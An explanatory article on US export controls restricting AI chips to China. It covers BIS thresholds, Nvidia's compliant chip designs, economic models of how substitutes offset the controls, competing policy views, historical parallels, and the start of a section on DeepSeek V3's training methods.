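# Unintended strategic responses to restrictions on a rival's AI compute

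## What has been restricted, and what counts as an unintended response

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines China would need to make them itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues these restrictions as export controls, which forbid the sale of an item abroad or require a license for it. The controls are meant to limit China's compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Chinese companies and the Chinese government have since built models that need fewer chips, released models for anyone to download, smuggled chips, rented them in other countries, funded a domestic chip industry and imposed export restrictions of their own. The United States did not intend any of these responses. Analysts disagree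 about how much of this the controls caused and how much of the denied compute China regained as a result.

### Why the United States could restrict supply

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and most of the computation in building or using one consists of multiplying those numbers by others and adding up the results. Training builds the model in one long computation. Thousands of chips run for weeks or months and keep exchanging intermediate results, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. Inference runs the finished model each time someone uses it. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for every piece, so the speed of inference is often limited by how fast the chip can read memory rather than how fast it can do arithmetic. A chip can therefore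 be poor for training and very good for inference, as was one of the chips that Nvidia made for China.

Few companies can supply these chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and the Dutch government has withheld export licences for those machines to China since 2019. Because TSMC's plants use American equipment and nearly all chip designers use American software, BIS can restrict foreign-made chips through its foreign direct product rules, which extend US licensing to goods made abroad with American tools. According to CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, a Chinese company that designs an advanced chip with American software needs a US licence even to send the design file to TSMC.

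The official reasons were military at first. BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, described a broader aim, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should hold the largest lead it could. By January 2025, the White House described the purpose in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as keeping countries of concern from training advanced AI systems on chips sold abroad, while leaving them access for general uses such as telecommunications and banking.

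Whether a response counts as a failure of the controls depends on which of these aims they are judged against. Suppose a Chinese bank answers its customers with a chatbot that runs on permitted chips. The chatbot is not a failure if the aim is to stop China from training the most capable models, but it counts against the policy if the aim is the largest possible lead in AI, because it brings revenue to a Chinese developer. China's policy of military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology between civilian and military sectors, also makes it hard for an exporter to know who will end up using a chip. BIS therefore applied the chip rule to the whole country, which affected commercial firms as well as the armed forces.

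### The rules, and the chips Nvidia designed to fit them

BIS began in late August 2022 by sending letters to Nvidia and its competitor AMD notifying them of limits on their exports, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The general rule followed on 7 October. It covered chips, supercomputers, chipmaking machines and the help American citizens could give to Chinese chip plants. BIS would review most applications to ship a listed chip to China with a presumption of denial.

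A chip fell under the October 2022 rule only if it passed two marks at once. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score 4,800 or more on a measure of arithmetic speed. A year later, after companies complained that the measure was ambiguous, BIS, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), renamed it total processing performance (TPP) and defined it as follows:

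TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of the operation D = A × B + C. The factor of 2 reflects the industry's practice of counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage. If a chip's score still differs between bit lengths, the highest score counts.

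Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, peaks at 156 trillion multiply-and-add operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Its TPP is the same on 8-bit numbers, which it processes twice as fast. Its links carried 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 therefore exceeded the TPP threshold by 4% and exactly met the link-speed threshold. Its successor, the H100, has a TPP of about 15,800.

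The H100 is also the usual unit for adding up different chips. A chip's value in H100-equivalents (H100e) is its peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of one H100, so an A100 counts as about 0.32 H100e. This measure leaves out memory, links between chips and software.

Because the 2022 rule applied only to chips that met both thresholds, Nvidia could exempt a chip by lowering either its arithmetic performance or its link speed, and it chose link speed. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400. Their arithmetic performance stayed roughly the same. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, tries to count every chip that China has obtained, and uses data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate what Chinese customers bought.

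| Chip | Legal sales to China | What Nvidia cut | Estimated purchases | In H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | until October 2023 | link speed, from 600 to 400 GB/s | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| H800 | until October 2023 | link speed, from 900 to 400 GB/s | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| H20 | after October 2023, until April 2025 | arithmetic, to about 15% of an H100 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |

BIS concluded that chips below the 2022 thresholds could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and on 17 October 2023 it dropped link speed from the test. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence, which caught both the A800 and the H800. Buyers could still have avoided this threshold by combining many smaller chips, each below 4,800, so BIS added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic. A data-centre chip with a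 TPP as low as 1,600 needed a full licence if its density was at least 5.92. Below that density, a lighter tier required exporters to notify BIS and wait. It covered data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Neither tier applied to Nvidia's H20. It performs 148 trillion multiply-and-add operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Nvidia built it on the same piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much of the arithmetic hardware disabled. The density calculation still counts the whole area, so the result is about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold.

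But BIS had set no limit on memory, and Nvidia did not reduce it. The H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the H100. ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than an H100 for serving a finished model, although it counts for less than a sixth of one in H100e, which measures arithmetic performance. Chinese customers bought so many H20s that they total about 224,000 H100e, against 155,000 for the A800s and H800s together. This looks like the workaround that the performance density limit was supposed to prevent, using many weak chips in place of a few strong ones, though the steep rise in demand for AI in the same months may also explain some of the purchases. Sales figures cannot separate the two.

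In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20 as well, though it later reopened sales of the H20 and then of the stronger H200. The October 2023 rule had already extended the chip controls from China and Macau to 43 more countries, and to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, because BIS had seen reports of such subsidiaries buying chips and running data centres abroad. In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data, along with more chipmaking machines and more Chinese firms.

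The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the broadest and last of these rules, but it hardly operated. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and capped how many most countries could import. A government that aligned its own controls with the American ones could have doubled its cap, to as many as 100,000 chips. BIS also placed a control on the unpublished parameters of certain advanced models. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule remained formally in force for eighteen months, until BIS rescinded most of it in November 2026, as the same firm reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rescission was part of a rule that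 BIS (2026) issued mainly to limit the use of restricted chips over a network from data centres in third countries.

### What a shortage does to the price of substitutes

Nvidia redesigned its chips to keep a market, and buyers' responses follow a similar economic logic. An unrestricted developer buys chips until one more is worth only what it costs. When restrictions cut its supply, an additional chip becomes worth much more, because the developer now lacks compute for projects it values highly. Substitutes that were too expensive before become worth paying for, and the developer spends on each until the cost of one more unit of compute from that source rises to what the unit is worth.

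An invented example shows how the pieces interact. Suppose that when a country has C thousand chips, the next chip is worth 100 − C thousand dollars to it. At a price of $30,000 it buys 70,000 chips. Now ban all sales. Smuggled chips are available, but the cost of the next one is 40 + 2s thousand dollars once the country has smuggled in s thousand, since smugglers use up the easy routes first. Home-made equivalents cost 50 + d thousand dollars once it has made d thousand. Neither was worth having at the old price. After the ban the country expands both until

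40 + 2s = 50 + d = 100 − (s + d)

which gives s = 14 and d = 18. The country ends up with 32,000 chips in place of 70,000, and the next one would be worth $68,000 to it, more than double the old price. The substitutes have replaced 46% of the loss.

Suppose next that customs officers stop the smuggling completely. The country loses 14,000 chips, but this makes home-made chips more valuable, so the country raises their production from 18,000 to 25,000. Its total falls by only 7,000, and any estimate that counts seized or deterred chips as compute denied would overstate the effect by a factor of two. The factor of two depends on the invented numbers, but such an estimate would be too high in any case where the country can still expand some other source.

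More efficient training methods fit the scheme too, because they get more out of each chip. Unlike the other responses, a developer with plenty of chips also wants them, since it can use the savings to train a larger model.

The scheme does not account for time. Smugglers can respond within weeks, while a chip plant takes years to build, so the mix of substitutes just after a restriction is a poor guide to the mix five years later. Chipmakers also cut costs as they gain experience, so a restriction that pushes a country into making its own chips may permanently lower their cost. Governments also have aims beyond those of a buyer. The Chinese government may subsidise a chip that no Chinese developer would choose at its full cost, because it wants to be independent of foreign suppliers regardless of the expense.

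Still, China is using several substitutes at once. ChinaTalk puts the country's total compute at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Legally purchased foreign chips make up only about a sixth of it. The rest is Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Intent, cause and offset

Treating the other five-sixths as the measure of a policy's failure mixes up three questions: whether the officials who wrote the rules foresaw a response and accepted it, whether the rules caused it, and how much of the lost compute it replaced.

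BIS has to answer public comments, which leaves a record of its intent. One commenter warned that China might retaliate with trade restrictions. BIS replied in October 2023 that it considered such concerns but that they "cannot deter" it from protecting national security. Another feared that China would flood the world with cheap older chips. BIS acknowledged that spillovers were possible and said that the remedy lay with other authorities. A third pointed out that the controls had given Chinese suppliers of materials a significant boost. BIS said it was aware that Chinese firms might fill the gaps and had tried to pick "key gateway items" that China did not make. In its explanation of the 2023 rules, CSET also expected more pressure on Chinese companies to find domestic alternatives, and noted that they could still rent advanced chips from cloud companies.

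So several of the responses were unintended but foreseen, and BIS went ahead anyway. However, the replies date from a year after the first rule, so they are better evidence of what officials would tolerate in 2023 than of what they had predicted in 2022. There is less evidence from 2022. BIS later wrote that it had known there might be some unintended impacts, and that this was why it issued the rule in a provisional form and asked for comments. It also defended the lack of a transition period by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment, a response it foresaw and acted to prevent.

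Showing that a restriction caused a response also requires estimating what would have happened without the restriction. This is easy for the A800, because the only reason to slow down the links on an A100 was to satisfy the October 2022 rule. It is hard for most of the responses discussed below. China had announced before the controls that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, as BIS noted in 2022, and some of its spending on chips would have happened anyway. In the invented example, the home-made chips were too expensive to be worth making before the ban. If they had initially cost $20,000 instead of $50,000, the country would already have been making some, and only the increase would count as a response.

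The offset is the share of the lost compute that the responses replace. If U is what the rival would have had with no restriction, N what it would have had under the restriction with no response, and A what it actually has, then

offset = (A − N) / (U − N)

Of these, only A can be measured more or less directly, and even so the 90% range for China's total spans a factor of more than two and a half. U is entirely counterfactual. Nobody knows how many H100s Chinese companies would have bought in 2024 if Nvidia had been free to sell them, so the 1.5 million H20s they did buy cannot be converted into a percentage.

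The offset also depends on how the chips are used. The H800 gave Chinese developers the same arithmetic capacity as the H100 but exchanged data between chips more slowly, a handicap mainly in large training runs. The H20 had 15% of an H100's arithmetic capacity for training but perhaps outperformed an H100 for inference. A control that effectively limits a rival's ability to train new models can therefore leave it quite well supplied for running the models it already has.

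## Three views of what restriction provokes

Hardly anyone denies that China has responded to the controls. The dispute is over how much of the lost compute those responses replace. Some critics believe they have replaced more than was lost, or soon will, so that the offset exceeds 100% and the controls make China stronger. Supporters think the responses recover only part of the loss and that the remaining gap does more damage each year. Officials in the second Trump administration have favoured a third course, selling China limited numbers of weaker chips so that it keeps depending on American ones.

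### Restriction backfires

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with models that performed close to the best American ones and, it said, took a fraction of the computing power to train. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) concluded that "scarcity fosters innovation". American engineers had little reason to economise because they could always add more chips. Chinese engineers couldn't, so they put their effort into training methods that needed less computing. Brookings expected China to make leading chips of its own eventually, and then to have both the chips and the methods.

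The argument that chip shortages make Chinese developers better is consistent only if engineers keep the methods they learn during a shortage after it ends. If their skill depended on the shortage continuing, a China with plenty of chips should be less of a worry, and the United States would have no reason to fear Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips.

Critics also argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the controls had given Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster (AFP, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, 2025). He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years, and five months later he put it at zero (Ma, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, 2025).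 *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) named Huawei as the main beneficiary and stressed uncertainty more than price. On this reasoning, even the threat of a restriction does some of the same damage, because a company planning a data centre cannot rely on a supplier it may lose when the rules next change. It invests instead in one it can count on, even if the chips are worse.

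Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, extends the point to chipmaking machines. When a Chinese plant cannot buy American machines, Chinese toolmakers can use the plant to test and improve theirs. Memory chips are easier to make than processors and do not need the most advanced lithography, so the toolmakers learn on memory and apply the experience to processors. Some Chinese toolmakers now compete with American ones outside China.

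The last part of the case is that lost sales in China mean less research in the United States. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argues that the US market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is a Washington think tank whose supporters include corporations. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Huang has valued the closed Chinese market at $50 billion, and notes that Nvidia has a financial interest in reopening it. The cost of losing China depends on whether other customers would buy the same chips. When the Trump administration approved sales of the H200 to China, one condition was that American buyers had an adequate supply, which suggests that officials thought chips might run short. As long as Nvidia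 can sell nearly everything it can get made, losing China costs it little. The argument is stronger over a longer period, in which Nvidia could have ordered more capacity, and for toolmakers, which Triolo sees as the main casualties.

Some critics who hold the backfire view think the United States restricts the wrong thing, while others think it restricts far too much. ITIF would keep the controls on chipmaking machines, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Triolo would lift every control on memory-making machines and move the threshold for advanced processors from the 16- and 14-nanometre manufacturing processes named in the 2022 rules to 3 or 2 nanometres. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) rejects the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint but recommends keeping controls on them, along with limits on large training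 runs and checks on who uses the strongest models through the cloud.

### The economics of scarcity and invention

The claim that scarcity fosters innovation has a long history in economics. John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors turn to methods that use less of it. Hicks was writing about labour, where high wages encourage labour-saving machines. Applied to chips, the theory predicts that a country where chips have become expensive will develop software that needs fewer of them.

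The economist W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to reduce its total costs, so a dollar saved on a cheap input is worth as much as a dollar saved on an expensive one. An American developer that spends billions on compute gains more from a method that saves 10% of it than a Chinese developer that spends a tenth as much. High prices alone therefore do not explain why the Chinese developer would search harder for such methods.

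Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) gives a more exact answer. Inventors in his model seek profit, and two forces pull them in opposite directions. An invention that gets more out of a scarce input is valuable because the input is expensive, but an invention that works with an abundant input has more users. Let K be the quantity of compute, L the quantity of the other inputs, mainly researchers, and A<sub>K</sub> and A<sub>L</sub> the efficiency with which developers use each. In the simplest version of the model, invention settles where

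A<sub>K</sub> / A<sub>L</sub> = constant × (K / L)<sup>σ − 1</sup>

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, as the backfire view requires, researchers are a poor substitute for chips, the exponent is negative, and a shortage of chips directs invention towards saving them. If σ is above 1, the effect reverses, and invention is directed towards using the more abundant input.

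Even then, the model produces only a partial recovery for any σ above zero. If σ = 0.5 and the supply of chips is halved, efficiency in using chips rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, relative to efficiency in using researchers. Effective compute, which is chips multiplied by the efficiency of their use, falls to 0.5 × 1.41 = 0.71 of its old level on the same relative measure, so invention replaces about 41% of the loss. The equation covers only the direction of invention, but the Brookings argument also requires the total amount to rise. That could happen if engineers with plenty of chips had been overlooking savings they could have made.

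AI fits Hicks's theory badly in one respect. The inventor of a labour-saving machine does not need a large supply of cheap labour to invent it, but the inventor of a better training method usually needs chips to test it. Lennart Heim, then a compute researcher at the RAND Corporation, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024, that many efficiency gains come from running large numbers of experiments. A chip shortage therefore raises the reward for saving compute but also makes it harder to find out how.

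### Earlier bans and blockades

Critics of export controls often cite Britain's attempt to keep other countries from getting its textile machinery. Parliament had already forbidden skilled artisans to take their trades abroad, and from 1774 it passed a series of acts against exporting textile tools and machines. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 and built spinning machines there from memory. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800. Parliament let artisans leave freely from 1824 and lifted the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. By then, several countries had their own machine builders.

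The parallel works best for ideas about AI. A training method can leave a company in an employee's head, just as the design of a spinning frame did, and Heim complained that anyone who went to the right parties in San Francisco could pick up ideas that bring large gains in efficiency. The parallel works poorly for chipmaking machines. Slater needed a few capable craftsmen, wood and iron, while copying an ASML lithography machine would take thousands of specialised parts and the experience of the people who make them, which Heim noted that thieves of ASML's designs would still lack. The British ban also did not fail in every sense. Britain remained the world's largest cotton manufacturer throughout, and although the ban did not stop rivals from learning to spin by machine, it may have delayed them. Supporters of the chip controls now claim mainly that the controls delay rivals.

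When the American Civil War suddenly cut off most of Britain's cotton in the 1860s, mills turned to Indian cotton, which was harder to clean and prepare. W. Walker Hanlon, in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015), found a surge in British patents for machines that dealt with those problems. The inventors were making a poor substitute usable, which resembles writing software for Huawei's chips more than training a model on fewer Nvidia ones. After the war, American cotton regained its dominance in the British market. Unlike the British mill owners, though, Chinese developers have a government urging them to stay independent of American suppliers.

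In Napoleonic France, the effect of protection lasted. Réka Juhász, in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), compared French regions that the wars cut off from British trade to different degrees. The better protected regions built more capacity for spinning cotton by machine and were still ahead decades after the wars ended. This is good evidence that a protected market can establish an industry, as Huang and Castro say it has for Huawei. But French spinners could build or smuggle working machines, while a Chinese chip plant, even with a protected market, still cannot buy the machines that print the finest patterns.

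Milton Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, draws a more recent parallel. In the 1990s the United States tried to control exports of cryptography as a weapon, gave up under pressure from business and civil society, and went on to lead the market. But anyone can copy encryption software for free, and foreign programmers could write their own, so the analogy is good for controls on published models but weak for controls on chips. Chatham House draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. It thinks US restrictions on early semiconductors made sense then because computing power depended almost entirely on hardware, and that better algorithms have since weakened that link.

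### Restriction works despite its side effects

Heim argues that DeepSeek's success does not show that the controls failed, mainly because of timing. The October 2022 rule let Nvidia sell the H800 for another year, and DeepSeek had reportedly stocked up on A100s before the rules tightened. A developer that already has enough chips for today's models will not notice a restriction until the next models need many more. Heim expected the gap to widen again if training came to need millions of chips instead of about 20,000.

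His positive case is that a shortage of chips compounds:

- With fewer chips, a developer runs fewer experiments and learns less from them.
- It can also serve fewer people, perhaps 1 million users where it might have had 10 million. It then collects less data for training and earns less money to spend on chips for the next model.
- AI models increasingly help with AI research, so a developer with ten times the compute can put something like ten times as many automated researchers to work.

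Compounding by this route also requires a lasting handicap, not just a single loss of chips. Suppose two developers start with equal numbers of chips and spend all their revenue on more. The first earns enough each year to double its stock. If the second pays the same price, it doubles its stock too, and the ratio between them never changes. But if restrictions make each chip cost the second developer 50% more, because it pays smugglers or buys worse hardware, its stock grows by only two-thirds a year. After five years, the first developer has about two and a half times as many chips. A government could cancel the handicap by giving the second developer a grant equal to half its revenue every year. Heim concedes that Chinese subsidies can weaken the cycle in this way.

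More efficient methods do not help a developer with fewer chips catch up if those methods become public. Heim calls such methods compute multipliers. When a developer publishes a method that doubles what a chip can do, every developer that adopts it doubles its effective compute, and one with ten times the chips keeps its tenfold lead. DeepSeek described its methods in a public paper. A multiplier helps a developer with fewer chips catch up only if rivals with more chips cannot use it, already have something like it, or gain little from further compute.

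In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, makes the strongest counterfactual case that the controls held China back. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. Miller thinks SMIC would then have bought many more with state support and would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. Western chipmakers, expecting low prices, would have invested less. In reality, China was still a marginal producer in 2025. Compared with that counterfactual, the growth in Huawei's output since 2022 is a partial recovery from a much larger loss.

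Miller is less impressed by the controls on the chips themselves. In the AI Frontiers article he concludes that they have not seriously slowed improvement in the quality of Chinese models, though they may have made it harder to offer those models to many users. He had also pointed out to Heim that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, which is odd for a country supposed to be short of them. Low rents could mean weak demand or badly run data centres, but they are still a problem for the compounding argument, because a shortage that does not raise prices is unlikely to be holding developers back.

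Supporters also doubt that the controls caused everything that followed them. ITIF, a critic of the controls, acknowledges that China set up national investment funds for semiconductors in 2014 and 2019, years before the October 2022 rule. Mueller, another critic, says Beijing wants self-sufficiency and has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. If so, some of the effort to replace American chips would have gone ahead even if Nvidia had been free to sell to China.

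Supporters of the controls treat smuggling as a reason to enforce them. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist called for enforcement in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. An analyst named Sanders told The Cipher Brief that the United States could reduce smuggling to negligible levels if it had the political will, for example by requiring chips that can verify their location. Even with smuggling at present levels, he argued, the controls impose "a large differential cost" on Chinese developers.

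This view also has supporters with a commercial stake in it. Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, called selling the H200 to China "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Mueller accuses the leading American labs of wanting protection from Chinese competitors. Amodei and Huang have opposing commercial interests, but their interests are not evidence of who is right.

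### Sell weaker chips

On 15 July 2025, as the administration reopened sales of the H20 to China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that China was "more than capable" of making its own chips, so the United States should "keep one step ahead of what they can build". He called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Quartz quoted him as saying the aim was to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips, networking and software on which they build. The software makes the stack hard to leave, because a developer that has written its programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, has to rewrite and test much of its work to move to a Huawei chip.

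David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, emphasised the effect on Huawei. He said the United States should not sell China its best chips, but called the H20 a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). He argued that H20 sales would take market share from Huawei in China and make it harder for the company to expand abroad, a purpose that Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) also described. Chipmakers need large orders to pay for the next design and to learn how to make it well, so Huawei would improve more slowly without customers.

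Sacks and Lutnick agree with the critics about what a ban does and with the supporters that the best chips matter. Huang's position has come close to theirs. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the world should build its AI on American technology, and that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

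Selling the rival cheap chips reduces its home production but increases its total compute. In the invented country from the first section, a complete ban led to 18,000 home-made chips and 14,000 smuggled ones. If the seller instead supplies 20,000 cheap chips, an additional chip is worth less to the country, so home production and smuggling each fall to 10,000, but the total rises from 32,000 to 40,000. Of every ten chips sold, four replace home-made ones, two replace smuggled ones and four add to the rival's compute. To end home production altogether, the seller has to supply 45,000 chips, and the country then has 50,000.

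These proportions follow from the invented costs, but the trade-off is general, and it gets worse if the rival's government intervenes. Suppose the government pays to keep home production at 18,000 whatever happens. The same 20,000 chips then displace only smuggled ones, and the total rises to about 45,000. The seller has increased its rival's compute without taking any customers from the rival's industry. If the government forbids the purchases instead, the outcome is the same as under the ban.

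Opponents of the sales doubt that there was much business to take from Huawei. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote to Lutnick that Nvidia can produce H20s at a scale its Chinese competitors cannot rival. If Huawei cannot meet demand, a ban mostly leaves Chinese developers with fewer chips, and lifting it mostly gives them more. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that selling the H200 helps Chinese firms in the short term to make up their shortage of compute for training frontier models.

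The policy also depends on how weak the weaker chips are. Jake Sullivan had abandoned the older practice of keeping a fixed distance ahead, and Sacks and Lutnick revived it without specifying the distance. In July 2025 they defended the H20, and by December the administration had approved the much stronger H200. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the eased rules would reduce the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Triolo would loosen the rules further and restrict only Nvidia's newest designs, which makes his version of the backfire view a more permissive version of this one.

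The administration has not stayed united behind the policy. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued in June 2026 for tight controls on chipmaking machines. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly accused Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China (PBS News, *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*, 2026). Smuggling is a particular problem for this policy because a Chinese developer that can get the best chips illegally has less reason to settle for the fourth best.

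### What each view predicts

The three views differ on five factual questions. Not all of their proponents have addressed every question, so some of the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | Restriction backfires | Restriction works | Sell weaker chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has scarcity made Chinese AI more efficient? | Yes, and faster than at developers with plenty of chips | Efficiency rises everywhere, and developers with more chips find more of it | Somewhat, and legal sales would ease the pressure |
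| Does scarcity explain open release? | Yes, and it spreads Chinese technology | Largely, and it is a sign that labs cannot serve users themselves | Perhaps, but the models stay tuned to Nvidia's chips while Nvidia sells |
| How much restricted compute leaks? | A great deal, and enforcement mostly shifts the route | A costly and limited amount, which enforcement can reduce | Less once buyers have a legal source |
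| Have the controls sped up China's chip industry? | Yes, beyond what its government had planned | Little on balance, because it lacks the machines | Yes, as long as Nvidia is absent |
| Does easing reverse the response? | Only in part, because buyers no longer trust the supply | China buys the chips and keeps building its own | Yes, buyers return and Huawei loses orders |

Efficiency gains by Chinese developers are evidence of a response to the controls only if they exceed American developers' gains over the same years or address something the controls took away. A method that reduced traffic between chips, to cope with the H800's slower links, would be better evidence than one that any developer would have wanted.

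The first two views are both compatible with the idea that a chip shortage leads Chinese labs to publish their models' parameters, since a lab without the chips to serve many users can let them run the model themselves. The views differ on what the lab gains. Critics of the controls see Chinese models spreading around the world, while Heim's cycle implies that the lab has given up revenue it needs for its next model. If labs stopped publishing after they got more chips, that would support the idea that scarcity was the reason they published.

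People often conflate how many chips leak through now with how many would leak through if the government tried harder to stop them. A large current flow is consistent with both the critics' belief that enforcement is futile and Sanders's belief that it has been half-hearted, so only a change in enforcement can show which is right.

The controls push Huawei's output both up and down, so output alone can't settle the question about domestic chips. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips send customers to Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can get made. Castro can be right about the first effect and Miller about the second. Judging the controls as a whole requires knowing which effect is larger, and judging any one rule requires separating the two.

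The reopening of US sales in 2025 is the closest thing to an experiment on the fifth question. The early result troubled Sacks, one of the policy's architects. In December 2025, days after President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, Sacks said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips", and guessed that they wanted independence in semiconductors, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Six months later, Castro wrote that Chinese agencies and industry associations were often the ones opposing a return to American suppliers. Refusal counts against the third view, which depends on China buying the chips. It also counts against the case for restriction, since a country badly short of compute should want whatever it can get. How much it counts against either depends on who refused. If developers turned down the chips because they no longer needed them, that would be evidence against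 a shortage. But if developers wanted the chips and could not get their own government's permission, the refusal would be evidence of how much compute Beijing will give up to support Huawei.

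## Has scarcity made Chinese AI development more efficient?

The case that a shortage of chips improved Chinese AI rests heavily on one model, DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek released it in December 2024 and trained it on 2,048 H800s, Nvidia chips with slowed links between them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the company's methods in unusual detail, which makes it possible to examine whether the controls had anything to do with each one.

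### How DeepSeek trained V3

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers, of which V3 has 61. Each layer has an attention step, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes the result and holds most of the parameters. A dense model uses every parameter on every token, but V3 is a mixture of experts. In all but its first three layers, the feed-forward step is divided into 257 smaller networks, called experts. One expert processes every token, and a router scores the other 256 and activates the top eight. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, about 5.5%, on any one token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the computation needed for training at about 250 billion operations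 per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B.

Much of this saving can be lost if the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, because the chips that hold them fall behind while the others wait. Developers usually penalise imbalance during training, but a heavy penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on an adjustable bias, which it added to each expert's score. After every training step it lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised the bias of underused ones by a small fixed amount. The bias affects which experts receive a token but not how much weight their outputs get.

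DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and saves memory. But 8 bits can express only 256 different values, so one very large number reduces the precision of all the numbers that share its scale. DeepSeek limited this effect by giving a separate scale to every group of 128 intermediate results and every 128-by-128 block of parameters. The H800 also kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up 8-bit products, and in a preliminary test on sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2%. To reduce this error, DeepSeek moved the partial sums into 32-bit registers after every 128 terms. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error in a 16-bit run.

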